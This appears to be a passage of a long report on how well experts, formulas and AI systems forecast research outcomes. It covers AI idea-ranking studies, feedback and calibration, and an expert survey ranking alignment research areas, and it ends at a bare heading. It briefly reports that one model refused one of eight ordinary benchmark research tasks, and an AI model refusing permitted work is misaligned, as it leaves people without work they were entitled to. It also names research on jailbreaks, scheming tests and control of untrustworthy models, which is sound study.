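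A formula predicts less well when its criteria no longer measure what they were chosen to measure. Suppose a funder's formula rewards applicants for the number of papers they have published. Applicants who know this can split their work into more, smaller papers, and the count then stops distinguishing productive researchers from the rest. Technology can have the same effect without anyone gaming the formula, for instance if the formula rewards a skill that used to limit projects and new tools make that skill easy to obtain.

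The Canadian outcome model did much worse on later ideas, possibly because of both drift and overfitting. Dawes's equal weights avoid overfitting because they aren't estimated from data, but drift can still affect them. Regular refitting helps where new results keep arriving, but it isn't possible in a field that produces only a handful of results per decade. Lo, Siah and Wong refitted their drug models on successive five-year windows, and the predictions improved over time as the data got better.

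### Which of two AI research ideas works better?

AI research produces results quickly, and many papers test several methods on the same benchmarks (standard tests). Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used these papers to build a prediction exercise in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. The predictor reads descriptions of two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and predicts which will win on more of the benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper's results, so the testing conditions are comparable.

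Researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a tool that finds and summarises earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Each newer pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so the model couldn't have learned the result from that data.

The human comparison used 45 harder pairs from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, on topics that included alignment. It involved 25 researchers, five per topic, who spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction. Majority votes within each group of five were right on 48.9% of pairs, and the AI system was right on 64.4%.

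The experts got 22 of the 45 pairs right, and the AI system got 29. Two equally good predictors judging separate sets of 45 pairs would differ by that much about one time in seven, so the AI system's lead may be due to chance. The experts' failure to do better than a coin flip is more striking. Even the best expert on each topic, picked after the results were known, reached only 60% accuracy.

Wen and colleagues also report that individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, and compare this with agreement among conference reviewers. The experts' rate is only slightly above chance. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's own toss counts toward that majority.

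The system's accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea won, so it doesn't seem to have done well by always choosing the newer one. That strategy could work because a paper's own method usually wins in its results. The system did rely on some surface features. It was right about 81% of the time when the winning idea was the more specialised of the two, but 62% when the winner was the less specialised.

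The fine-tuning made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with the same search tool, which the paper treats as random guessing. That slightly understates the result, because the model had to give the same correct answer with the ideas in either order, and random guessing would do this only 25% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an older model, raised its score only from 45.0% to 53.7%, perhaps because its knowledge of AI research ended in 2021. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller fine-tuned models can now match or beat frontier models at a similar task, though it covers only NLP.

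The test most like a real funding decision used 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and always choosing the existing method might also do well if most new ideas fail.

### Ratings before and after the work

Those unpublished ideas came from an experiment by Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), described in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They started with research ideas that experts had already rated as written proposals. NLP researchers had written some of the ideas, and Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others. They then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out. Humans had written 19 of the assigned ideas, and AI had generated 24. The researchers spent 103 hours on average carrying out their ideas, and each wrote a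 short paper on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average rating (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

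Before the projects were carried out, the AI ideas scored clearly higher on all four ratings. Afterward they scored lower on all four, although with 43 projects these new gaps could be due to chance. The AI ideas' ratings fell further than the other group's, and that difference is statistically significant. A funder relying on the first ratings would have preferred the AI ideas, with no apparent benefit.

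For anyone who ranks projects, the ratings within each group matter more. The reviewers' forecasts of the human ideas' effectiveness were almost exactly right on average, but their correlation with the effectiveness ratings after execution was 0.02. For the overall rating, the correlation was 0.16 among human ideas and −0.09 among AI ideas. So the experts could hardly tell which human ideas would work, much like the oncologists who forecast cancer trials. Nineteen human ideas are too few to settle this, since a true correlation of nearly 0.5 could produce an observed 0.02. The ratings after execution were also opinions, and noise in them pulls the correlation towards zero.

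Part of the problem was that several reviewers scored ideas as though the experiments would succeed, writing that an idea would be exciting if they did. After execution, reviewers could see whether the method worked, and they noticed weak baselines, high computing costs and other problems that weren't apparent from the proposals. Changes to the plans during execution explain little of the fall in scores. The executors dropped a planned study with human raters from six AI ideas because it was too expensive, but Si and colleagues got the same overall result without those six.

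Asking reviewers for probabilities and payoffs, as with a split panel, would avoid some of this confusion. The ideas in this study were all about prompting, or improving the wording of instructions to a language model, and someone could test each within three months. Experts may do better or worse with larger projects.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at choosing experiments one at a time, using what they learned from each to choose the next. Researchers work this way, whereas reviewers normally rank projects once and then wait for the results.

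The comparison uses eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The human or AI being tested describes experiments but writes no code. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, runs the experiments and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, within five days. At least two of the 24 recruited experts tried each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt was the standard for comparison.

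The main measure is how much computing time experts and models need to reach the same result. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average AI attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

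The human standard is demanding because it is the best of several human attempts, while the model's figure is an average over six attempts per task. However, Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. The conclusion that it beat these experts is reasonably firm, but the exact multiple is uncertain because results varied so much between tasks.

The model beat the experts at finding improvements when a fast and accurate score was available. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, so a model had to come up with its own measure of progress. On these versions, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts' figures came from the easier versions, so this doesn't show that humans would win under equal conditions. It does suggest that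 the models' success depends partly on having a score to optimize.

The transcripts suggest another weakness. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment, while the strongest humans began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same one, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component with no precedent in the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Most successful attempts combined or adapted known methods.

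In a side test closer to what a reviewer does, models predicted an experiment's score from its description and from the earlier experiments in the same attempt, with their scores. Across 1,173 experiments, the best models' error was about halfway between that of a naive rule, which repeats the last score, and the smallest error that random variation allows. No humans took part, so it isn't clear whether experts would have done better.

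### AI forecasters against the best human ones

Studies of general forecasting have larger samples and stronger human forecasters for comparison. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the website Metaculus employs a similar group called Pros. Both groups mainly forecast politics, economics and technology rather than research projects.

Metaculus compares a team of ten human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reports that they scored −1.25 on 99 questions in spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer season. The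 Pros' lead in both 2026 seasons could easily be due to chance.

Individual Pros still look slightly stronger than individual bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer season, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08. As with human reviewers, a group's combined forecast is useful only if its members have relevant knowledge.

Results on ForecastBench, a separate test, were similar. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which often concern unusual events and are harder to answer from past data alone. However, the superforecasters had last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the institute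 had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. The firm says in *Not So Fast* that AI models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites the Pros' large leads on Metaculus, but those leads are from earlier seasons. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company and so has a commercial interest on the other side, reported in August in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus tournament.

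Across the 2026 results, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best humans on questions that resolve within months. An organisation that can't afford a team of superforecasters can now get forecasts of similar quality for a few dollars each. A funder could use these as a second opinion on whether a trial will recruit enough patients or a start-up will raise money by June.

### Beyond a few months

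These tests of AI all used outcomes that could be known quickly. A TasteVal attempt lasts at most five days, the projects in Si and colleagues' study took no more than three months, and the Metaculus questions in spring 2026 resolved by May. Wen and colleagues used results that researchers had already obtained on agreed benchmarks. None of the tests shows whether an AI model can rank research programmes that take ten years, or programmes whose supporters disagree about what would count as success.

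AI systems can also make longer-term forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two of them put the chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%. This agreement is reassuring only if the three don't share a mistake, and nobody will know that for years. The blog's author belongs to a movement that is spending heavily to bring about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, and the two systems put the chance of one at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside the range where they are reliable, but admitted that this looked bad after he had told other people to trust them.

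Old projects aren't a fair test of AI systems such as PRISM, Cooper's scoring model, because the training data may include the projects' outcomes. A fair test uses outcomes from after the training data ends, which for a new model means the last few months. The model will be obsolete long before ten-year results arrive. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 2015 and test its predictions for 2025, but the results would be weak evidence about much more capable systems trained on different material.

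A model fitted to experts' own decisions and a sum with equal weights are the only methods in this section that can be built without waiting for outcomes. An alignment funder could have reviewers rate agendas on a few criteria and add up the ratings, which would at least stop the ranking from depending on a reviewer's mood. But if the whole field is wrong about which criteria matter, the formula will consistently repeat the mistake.

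## How experts learn from results, and what happens without them

Experts, like fitted models, need past outcomes to learn from. After twenty years of ranking projects, a reviewer may have become very good at it or only more confident, depending largely on what they found out about the results.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied experts with impressive intuition, such as fire commanders who notice that a house is about to collapse. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. What the expert can observe must have a stable relationship to what happens later, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

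Caring for sick newborns can meet both conditions. Infections produce early signs, and nurses soon learn which babies were infected. Some nurses could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about specific cases found cues that weren't yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers have little chance of developing such a skill, because if public information could predict a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

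The same person can be skilled at one task and have no skill at a closely related one. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. This is a particular danger in project review. A chemist on a review panel has learned from thousands of reactions which ones work, but may have seen the final results of only a few research programmes. The chemist's confidence from laboratory work can easily carry over to ranking projects.

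Confidence in a judgment is poor evidence that it is right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could foresee how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value in predicting performance, but he felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, compared professions and found that experts did well in livestock judging, astronomy, chess, accounting and insurance analysis, among other fields. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly. The successful experts tended to judge things rather than human behaviour, to face similar problems repeatedly, and to find out whether they had been right. Project reviewers have something in common with both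 groups, since they judge both whether a device will work and whether people will buy it. But they also choose a few applicants from many, as admissions officers and personnel selectors do, and both of those groups did poorly.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" if feedback is missing or biased (Learning Spy, *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, 2015).

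His example of a kind environment is weather forecasting. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow will find out tomorrow whether it rained. Rain gauges record dry days as well as wet ones, and the forecast has no effect on the weather. When Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked American rain forecasts in the 1970s, they found that the stated probabilities closely matched how often it rained.

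Making many forecasts also helps. Someone who makes one a day can discover within about a year that her probabilities are five points too high. A drug company that finishes five projects a year would need 73 years to collect as many results. Weather forecasters also start from good computer models, so feedback doesn't explain all of their accuracy. According to Kahneman and Klein, they are worse at forecasting hail than at routine forecasts of temperature and rain.

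Hogarth illustrates a wicked environment with an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients. Many of them developed typhoid because he had infected them, and each new case made him more confident in his intuition.

### How a reviewer with no skill becomes confident

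In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of how people remain confident in judgments that have little or no validity. Their review, *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), explains that people usually see outcomes only for the options they judged favourably. An employer, for instance, can't observe how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A funder's money can also make its predictions come true by helping the projects it chose succeed.

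Suppose Victor has 100 proposals and money for 20. He has no skill, so his choices amount to a random draw. Each project has a 20% chance of success without his money and a 40% chance with it. The typical result is:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Rejected | 16 | 64 | 20% |

Victor sees only the first row. He knows that about 20% of projects in his field succeed, so he seems to be twice as good as chance.

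If he doesn't realise that the money helps, careful reasoning will make him overconfident. Say he starts by giving equal odds to two possibilities, that he has no skill and 20% of his picks will succeed, or that he is good and 40% will. Each success is twice as likely if he is good (40% against 20%), and each failure is three-quarters as likely (60% against 80%). The evidence from the 20 projects therefore multiplies the odds by:

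2⁸ × 0.75¹² = 8.1

His confidence that he is good rises from 50% to 89%. A second round with the same results takes it to 98.5%.

Tracking the rejected projects wouldn't be enough to correct Victor. With both rows of the table, he would find a correlation of 0.19 between his decisions and success, all of it due to the funding itself. He would have to check whether his scores predict success within each row, or fund some projects by lottery and see that they do just as well as his favourites.

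Besides funding, a high overall success rate can make reviewers look more skilled than they are. If 70% of all projects would succeed anyway, someone who picks 20 at random will typically see 14 succeed. Being very selective also makes a slightly skilled reviewer look more skilled. When 20% of projects succeed and a reviewer's scores correlate at 0.20 with outcomes, about 33% of the top-scoring 5% will succeed, compared with about 25% of the top-scoring half. Einhorn and Hogarth add that people tend to remember how many times something happened, rather than the share of opportunities in which it happened. Victor may remember his eight successes better than his twelve failures.

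*Behavioral Decision Theory* also describes a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives them better service, and they do tip better. To test his belief, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, which could cost him money if he is right. A funder who gives money to randomly chosen projects takes the same risk.

Very occasionally, an outsider forces this experiment on an organisation. In 1979, a new law required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had rejected largely because of impressions from interviews. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* reports that by the end of medical school and a further year of training, they had done about as well as the students the school had originally chosen. Both groups received the same training, so training can't explain the result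 as money does in Victor's case. But the extra students came from the applicants the school had interviewed, so the result doesn't mean that any applicant would have done as well.

### What each kind of bad feedback does

Delayed feedback harms discrimination more than calibration. An organisation that keeps its old scores can still calculate what percentage of projects with each score succeeded, and use those percentages as forecasts. They will be somewhat out of date, as drug success rates from 2003–2011 would be for a company still using them. But to get better at ranking projects, reviewers have to connect each result with what they noticed in a proposal perhaps ten years earlier, and by then many will have forgotten or left the panel.

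If reviewers never learn the results, practice can't improve their rankings or their probabilities. They may still rank projects well because they understand the subject, as the analysts in the Canadian inventor programme did despite hearing about only some outcomes. Their probabilities are more likely to be wrong, because they can know how a device works without knowing whether 5% or 25% of such devices succeed. A base rate from another organisation can help them set probabilities, but it can't help them rank projects.

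Noisy feedback is correct on average, but luck decides many individual cases. Reviewers can then learn the overall success rate much faster than they can learn what makes a project promising. If the true rate is 30%, about 84 results are enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points. But if half the projects have a certain feature, and 35% of those succeed compared with 25% of the others, it would take about 330 results to have even a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Few venture investors ever see that many of their companies succeed or fail, so they can easily mistake chance patterns for real ones.

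Misleading feedback is worse than none, because reviewers become surer of the wrong lesson as results accumulate. Their calibration can still look excellent. Suppose Victor gives each project he funds a 40% chance of success and 40% of them succeed, but the projects he rejected would have done at least as well. He is perfectly calibrated on the projects he funded, yet he is wrong to think he chose the better ones. A similar problem arises when an organisation judges its reviewers by a poor proxy for success. Reviewers who see only citation counts may learn to recognise work that will be popular, and may get worse at recognising important work if the two differ.

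### Can training make up for missing feedback?

People without training are usually overconfident on hard questions. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people were 65–70% confident on average but right only about half the time, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. One task was to judge whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. More information doesn't necessarily reduce overconfidence. In an earlier experiment by Stuart Oskamp, the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy grew as they read more of a case study.

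Feedback on calibration can reduce this overconfidence quickly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later had people make 200 probability judgments in each of eleven sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, but the improvement carried over only modestly to some other tasks and not at all to others. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people rely too much on evidence for the answer they already prefer. Asking people to write down a reason why their answer might be wrong improved their calibration, whereas asking for a supporting reason did not. A review panel could ask its reviewers for reasons they might be wrong without waiting for any project outcomes.

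The Good Judgment Project tested forecasting on more realistic questions by recruiting thousands of volunteers to predict world events. Volunteers randomly assigned to about an hour of training in probability, including how to use base rates, had Brier scores roughly 10% better than those of untrained volunteers. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the most accurate forecasters also benefited from working in teams.

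This is encouraging, but most of the project's questions resolved within a year, so forecasters kept getting feedback as they practised. The training also taught general reasoning habits, such as starting from a base rate. That habit should help reviewers state more accurate probabilities for drug projects, but they still need to know something about drugs to tell a good project from a bad one.

### Forecasts over decades

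Experts who make long-range forecasts wait a long time for results and get few of them. The funder Open Philanthropy looked for lessons in old forecasts that had looked at least ten years ahead, and learned little. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, its account of the search, reports that many forecasts were too vague to check, that few included probabilities, and that the data needed to check even a precise forecast may no longer exist.

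Philip Tetlock avoided the first problem by asking political experts for numerical probabilities, mostly about events in the next one to five years. In his 2005 book, he reported that specialists hardly outperformed experts from other fields and had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates. Kahneman and Klein took this as a sign that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history depends on too many accidents, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao being born boys rather than girls.

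Tetlock thinks many readers took too bleak a view of his findings, which only covered forecasts up to five years ahead. He had also collected a few longer forecasts in 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts of slow changes, such as which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would move.

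| Average Brier score | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted clearly better than non-specialists, almost entirely because they were better at telling which countries would go nuclear and which wouldn't. When specialists thought a country was more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Both groups were well calibrated. Specialists had no advantage in predicting border changes, where errors grew 2.5 times as fast with longer forecasts as they did for proliferation.

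So experts can sometimes predict events decades away, at least when change is slow and has recognisable causes. But the evidence is thin. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters were proliferation specialists, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' lead depends heavily on a few events, even though Tetlock and colleagues could score the forecasts for many countries over three periods.

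The forecasters also made a mistake that could affect anyone judging a long project. If an event has a constant chance *f* of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

A 10% chance in five years therefore becomes 41% in 25 years. Forecasters who started at 10% or more generally raised their estimates by less than this formula implies. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

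### Recent forecasts about AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about dangers to humanity and related trends. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this result and those on three standard AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. All four results came from rapid progress in the same kind of AI model, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

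The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology and expected too much progress, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to what people believed about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. An organisation therefore can't assume that the best short-term forecasters hold the most reliable long-term views, although three years of results are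 too few to rule out a connection.

Surveys about AI's longer-term future can also produce selective feedback. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. The panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts this question in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

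When a survey asks whether something will happen by 2040, the answer can be known years early only if it is yes. The survey's first results will therefore tend to come from events that happened sooner than expected, and events that don't happen won't count until the deadline.

### Feedback in five settings

The table compares the feedback that project reviewers get with what weather forecasters get. The delays are approximate.

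| Setting | Delay | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Hours to days | High: it rained or it didn't | Nearly complete, whatever the forecast |
| Industrial products | About two years to launch a modest product; five or more to know its profits | High for launch, lower for profit, which also depends on marketing and competitors | Low: cancelled products rarely reach the market |
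| Research grants | A few years for papers, longer for citations | Low: citations are a weak proxy for importance | Low: funders seldom follow rejected proposals |
| Drugs | About two years for one trial; 4–16 for a whole programme | High for trial results and approval, lower when a company stops for "strategic reasons" | Low for drugs the company drops, though rivals' similar drugs provide clues |
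| Start-ups | A year or two for later funding; often ten or more for a fund's final returns | High for cash returned, but luck has a large effect | Usually low, though many rejected companies continue with other investors' money |

Reviewers can't do much about the delay, but some could fill in missing results fairly easily. A venture firm can look up the companies it turned down, as the Chicago firm in Jang and Kaplan's study did, and a funder can search for papers by rejected applicants. A drug company has fewer options, because if it shelves a drug and nobody else develops it, no one will find out whether it would have worked.

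## The record of expert judgments about AI alignment research

Nobody seems to have published both the scores reviewers gave a set of alignment projects in advance and the results of those projects years later. The public record consists of one survey that ranks research areas, some reviews of old grants, a funder's scored predictions about grants of every kind, and a few forecasts that have not yet resolved.

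### A ranking of research areas

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI safety and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose the fields they knew and rated areas from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either scale, including everything on privacy and fairness, and ranked the other 76.

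The table shows the top six areas and some well-known approaches to alignment, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception and scheming | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
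| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding abilities that a model hides or nobody has measured | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 15 | Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 32 | Debate, where AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
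| 39 | Getting a model to report what it knows | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| 59 | Theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
| 60 | Finding the parts of a network that do particular jobs | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

The top area ranked first because all three of its raters gave it a 5 for importance. A fourth rater answering "neutral" would have dropped it to a tie for fourth, and one answering "disagree" would have dropped it to a tie for eighth. The bottom three areas also had three raters each, and no area with ten or more raters finished in the top five or the bottom four. Small groups produce extreme averages by chance, so we would expect this pattern even if the areas were about equally good.

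Sixteen experts rated the sixth-ranked area, more than rated any other, and they agreed unusually well. Even so, the margin of error puts its score between about 17 and 20, a range that covers third place to fifteenth. For an area with four raters whose ratings typically differ from the average by a point, the margin is about six points either way, roughly the gap between first place and 25th.

More raters wouldn't fix every problem, because each area had its own group of raters. A generous group would raise the scores of every area it rated, and the survey results don't show whether high scores reflect generosity or merit. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people whose papers they had used as examples of each area, so many experts were probably rating their own line of work. This could explain why all the areas on interactions between multiple AI agents, each with about seven raters,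 ranked in the top 30. It also weakens one of the survey's more hopeful findings, that 52 of the 53 experts rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales.

The rating scale has another weakness as a guide to funding. An expert who thinks an area could cut the risk by a tenth and one who thinks it could halve the risk may both "strongly agree" that the reduction is significant. The $10 million limit also lowers the ranking of work that needs more time or money. For example, restricting access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th.

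The published shortlist also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues say that their 15 "most promising" areas all averaged at least 4 on both scales, but the areas ranked 11th and 12th averaged below 4 on tractability. The shortlist omits two areas that did meet the threshold, ranked 16th and 19th.

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

The spread of the ratings may be more useful than the ranking. Experts agreed most about five areas, all with high average ratings: finding hidden abilities, multi-agent security, checking whether interpretability methods (tools for reading a model's internal workings) work, better evaluation methods, and monitoring AI agents. A funder can at least conclude that respondents saw little reason to object to these.

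The experts disagreed most about building AI systems that engineers can verify are safe. Twelve experts gave this area an average of 3.92 for importance, with a variance of 2.63. Eight scores of 5, three of 2 and one of 1 would produce those figures, so the average may hide a split between a majority who were very enthusiastic and a third who thought the work wouldn't help much.

The raters also disagreed about data centre security and about the search for the parts of a network that do particular jobs. So experts who favour testing interpretability methods may still disagree about one of the main approaches to interpretability. Seven people are too few to show how the wider field divides on this.

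O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional, which seems right. No later event could show that the importance ratings were wrong, because nobody can observe how much harm a solution would have prevented. The tractability ratings are easier to check, but only if someone spends the extra $10 million and decides beforehand what counts as progress.

### Open Philanthropy's predictions

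Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, has come closest to publishing a track record. When its staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions with a probability and a deadline. Prieto's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, staff had marked 382 as true and 361 as false, and most of the rest were overdue.

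The 743 scored predictions had an average Brier score of 0.217, against 0.250 for giving the base rate of about 50% every time. Prieto's slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), break this down:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate score = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

Resolution measures how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that don't. A resolution of 0.037 is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.38 between forecasts and outcomes, about the same as for the analysts in the first Canadian inventor sample. That isn't bad for forecasts that staff mostly made in seconds or minutes, but a quarter of the predictions did worse than a coin flip, and accuracy doesn't seem to have improved over time.

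The grantmakers' forecasts were well calibrated except above 90%, where only slightly more than half of the eight predicted events happened. A commenter on the forum version of Open Philanthropy's post noticed that several other groups of forecasts also looked a little too extreme. Prieto then fitted a line through the whole calibration curve and got a slope between 0.77 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect and anything lower suggests overconfidence. The grantmakers were probably slightly overconfident in general.

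Staff chose their own questions and usually scored their own answers, so they could have picked easy questions and scored themselves leniently. Choosing their own questions may also explain why predictions with distant deadlines were as accurate as those with near ones, since staff could avoid long-range questions that looked too hard to predict.

The bigger difficulty is that the predictions covered every cause Open Philanthropy funds, including hen welfare and vaccines, and many concerned milestones such as hiring staff. An alignment group can hire two researchers and publish three papers on schedule without making any AI system safer. Prieto similarly notes in the slides that the probability of an event is unrelated to its importance. The database also covers only approved grants, so it can't show whether the funder was right to prefer them to the proposals it turned down.

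Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make such predictions. In March 2026 it closed its separate Forecasting Fund, which paid for forecasting research and tools. It doesn't appear to have published an update of the 2022 figures, though many more predictions must have come due since then.

### Looking back at old grants

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants aimed at reducing large-scale risks, especially from AI. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reports the outcomes of 23 grants, worth $803,650 in total, after at least two years. Six had gone better than expected, five about as expected and three less well than hoped, and three had failed. There was too little information to judge the other six. Sempere excluded five more grants because of conflicts of interest.

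Sempere calls this a success rate of 30–40%. But 11 of the 23 grants (48%) had done at least as well as expected, and the figure would be 74% if all six unknown projects turned out well. The gap matters because Sempere relied on brief web searches and, after contacting some grantees, found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

The standard of success was also loose. Sempere rated a grant for videos about AI alignment as better than expected because average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere adds that it matters more whether the videos lead to more researchers or donors, or to some broader change, and that nobody knows whether they do. Another grant supported a community centre in Moscow, so the overall figure is weak evidence about research in particular.

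This check measured how the grants turned out, not whether the fund could rank them. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the fund chose that round's 21 grantees through independent votes followed by discussion. If it kept the votes, a better test may be possible by comparing them with the results, ideally for rejected applicants as well. Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better, so the votes would have to predict success better than that simple rule.

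### Manifund's $143,000 bet

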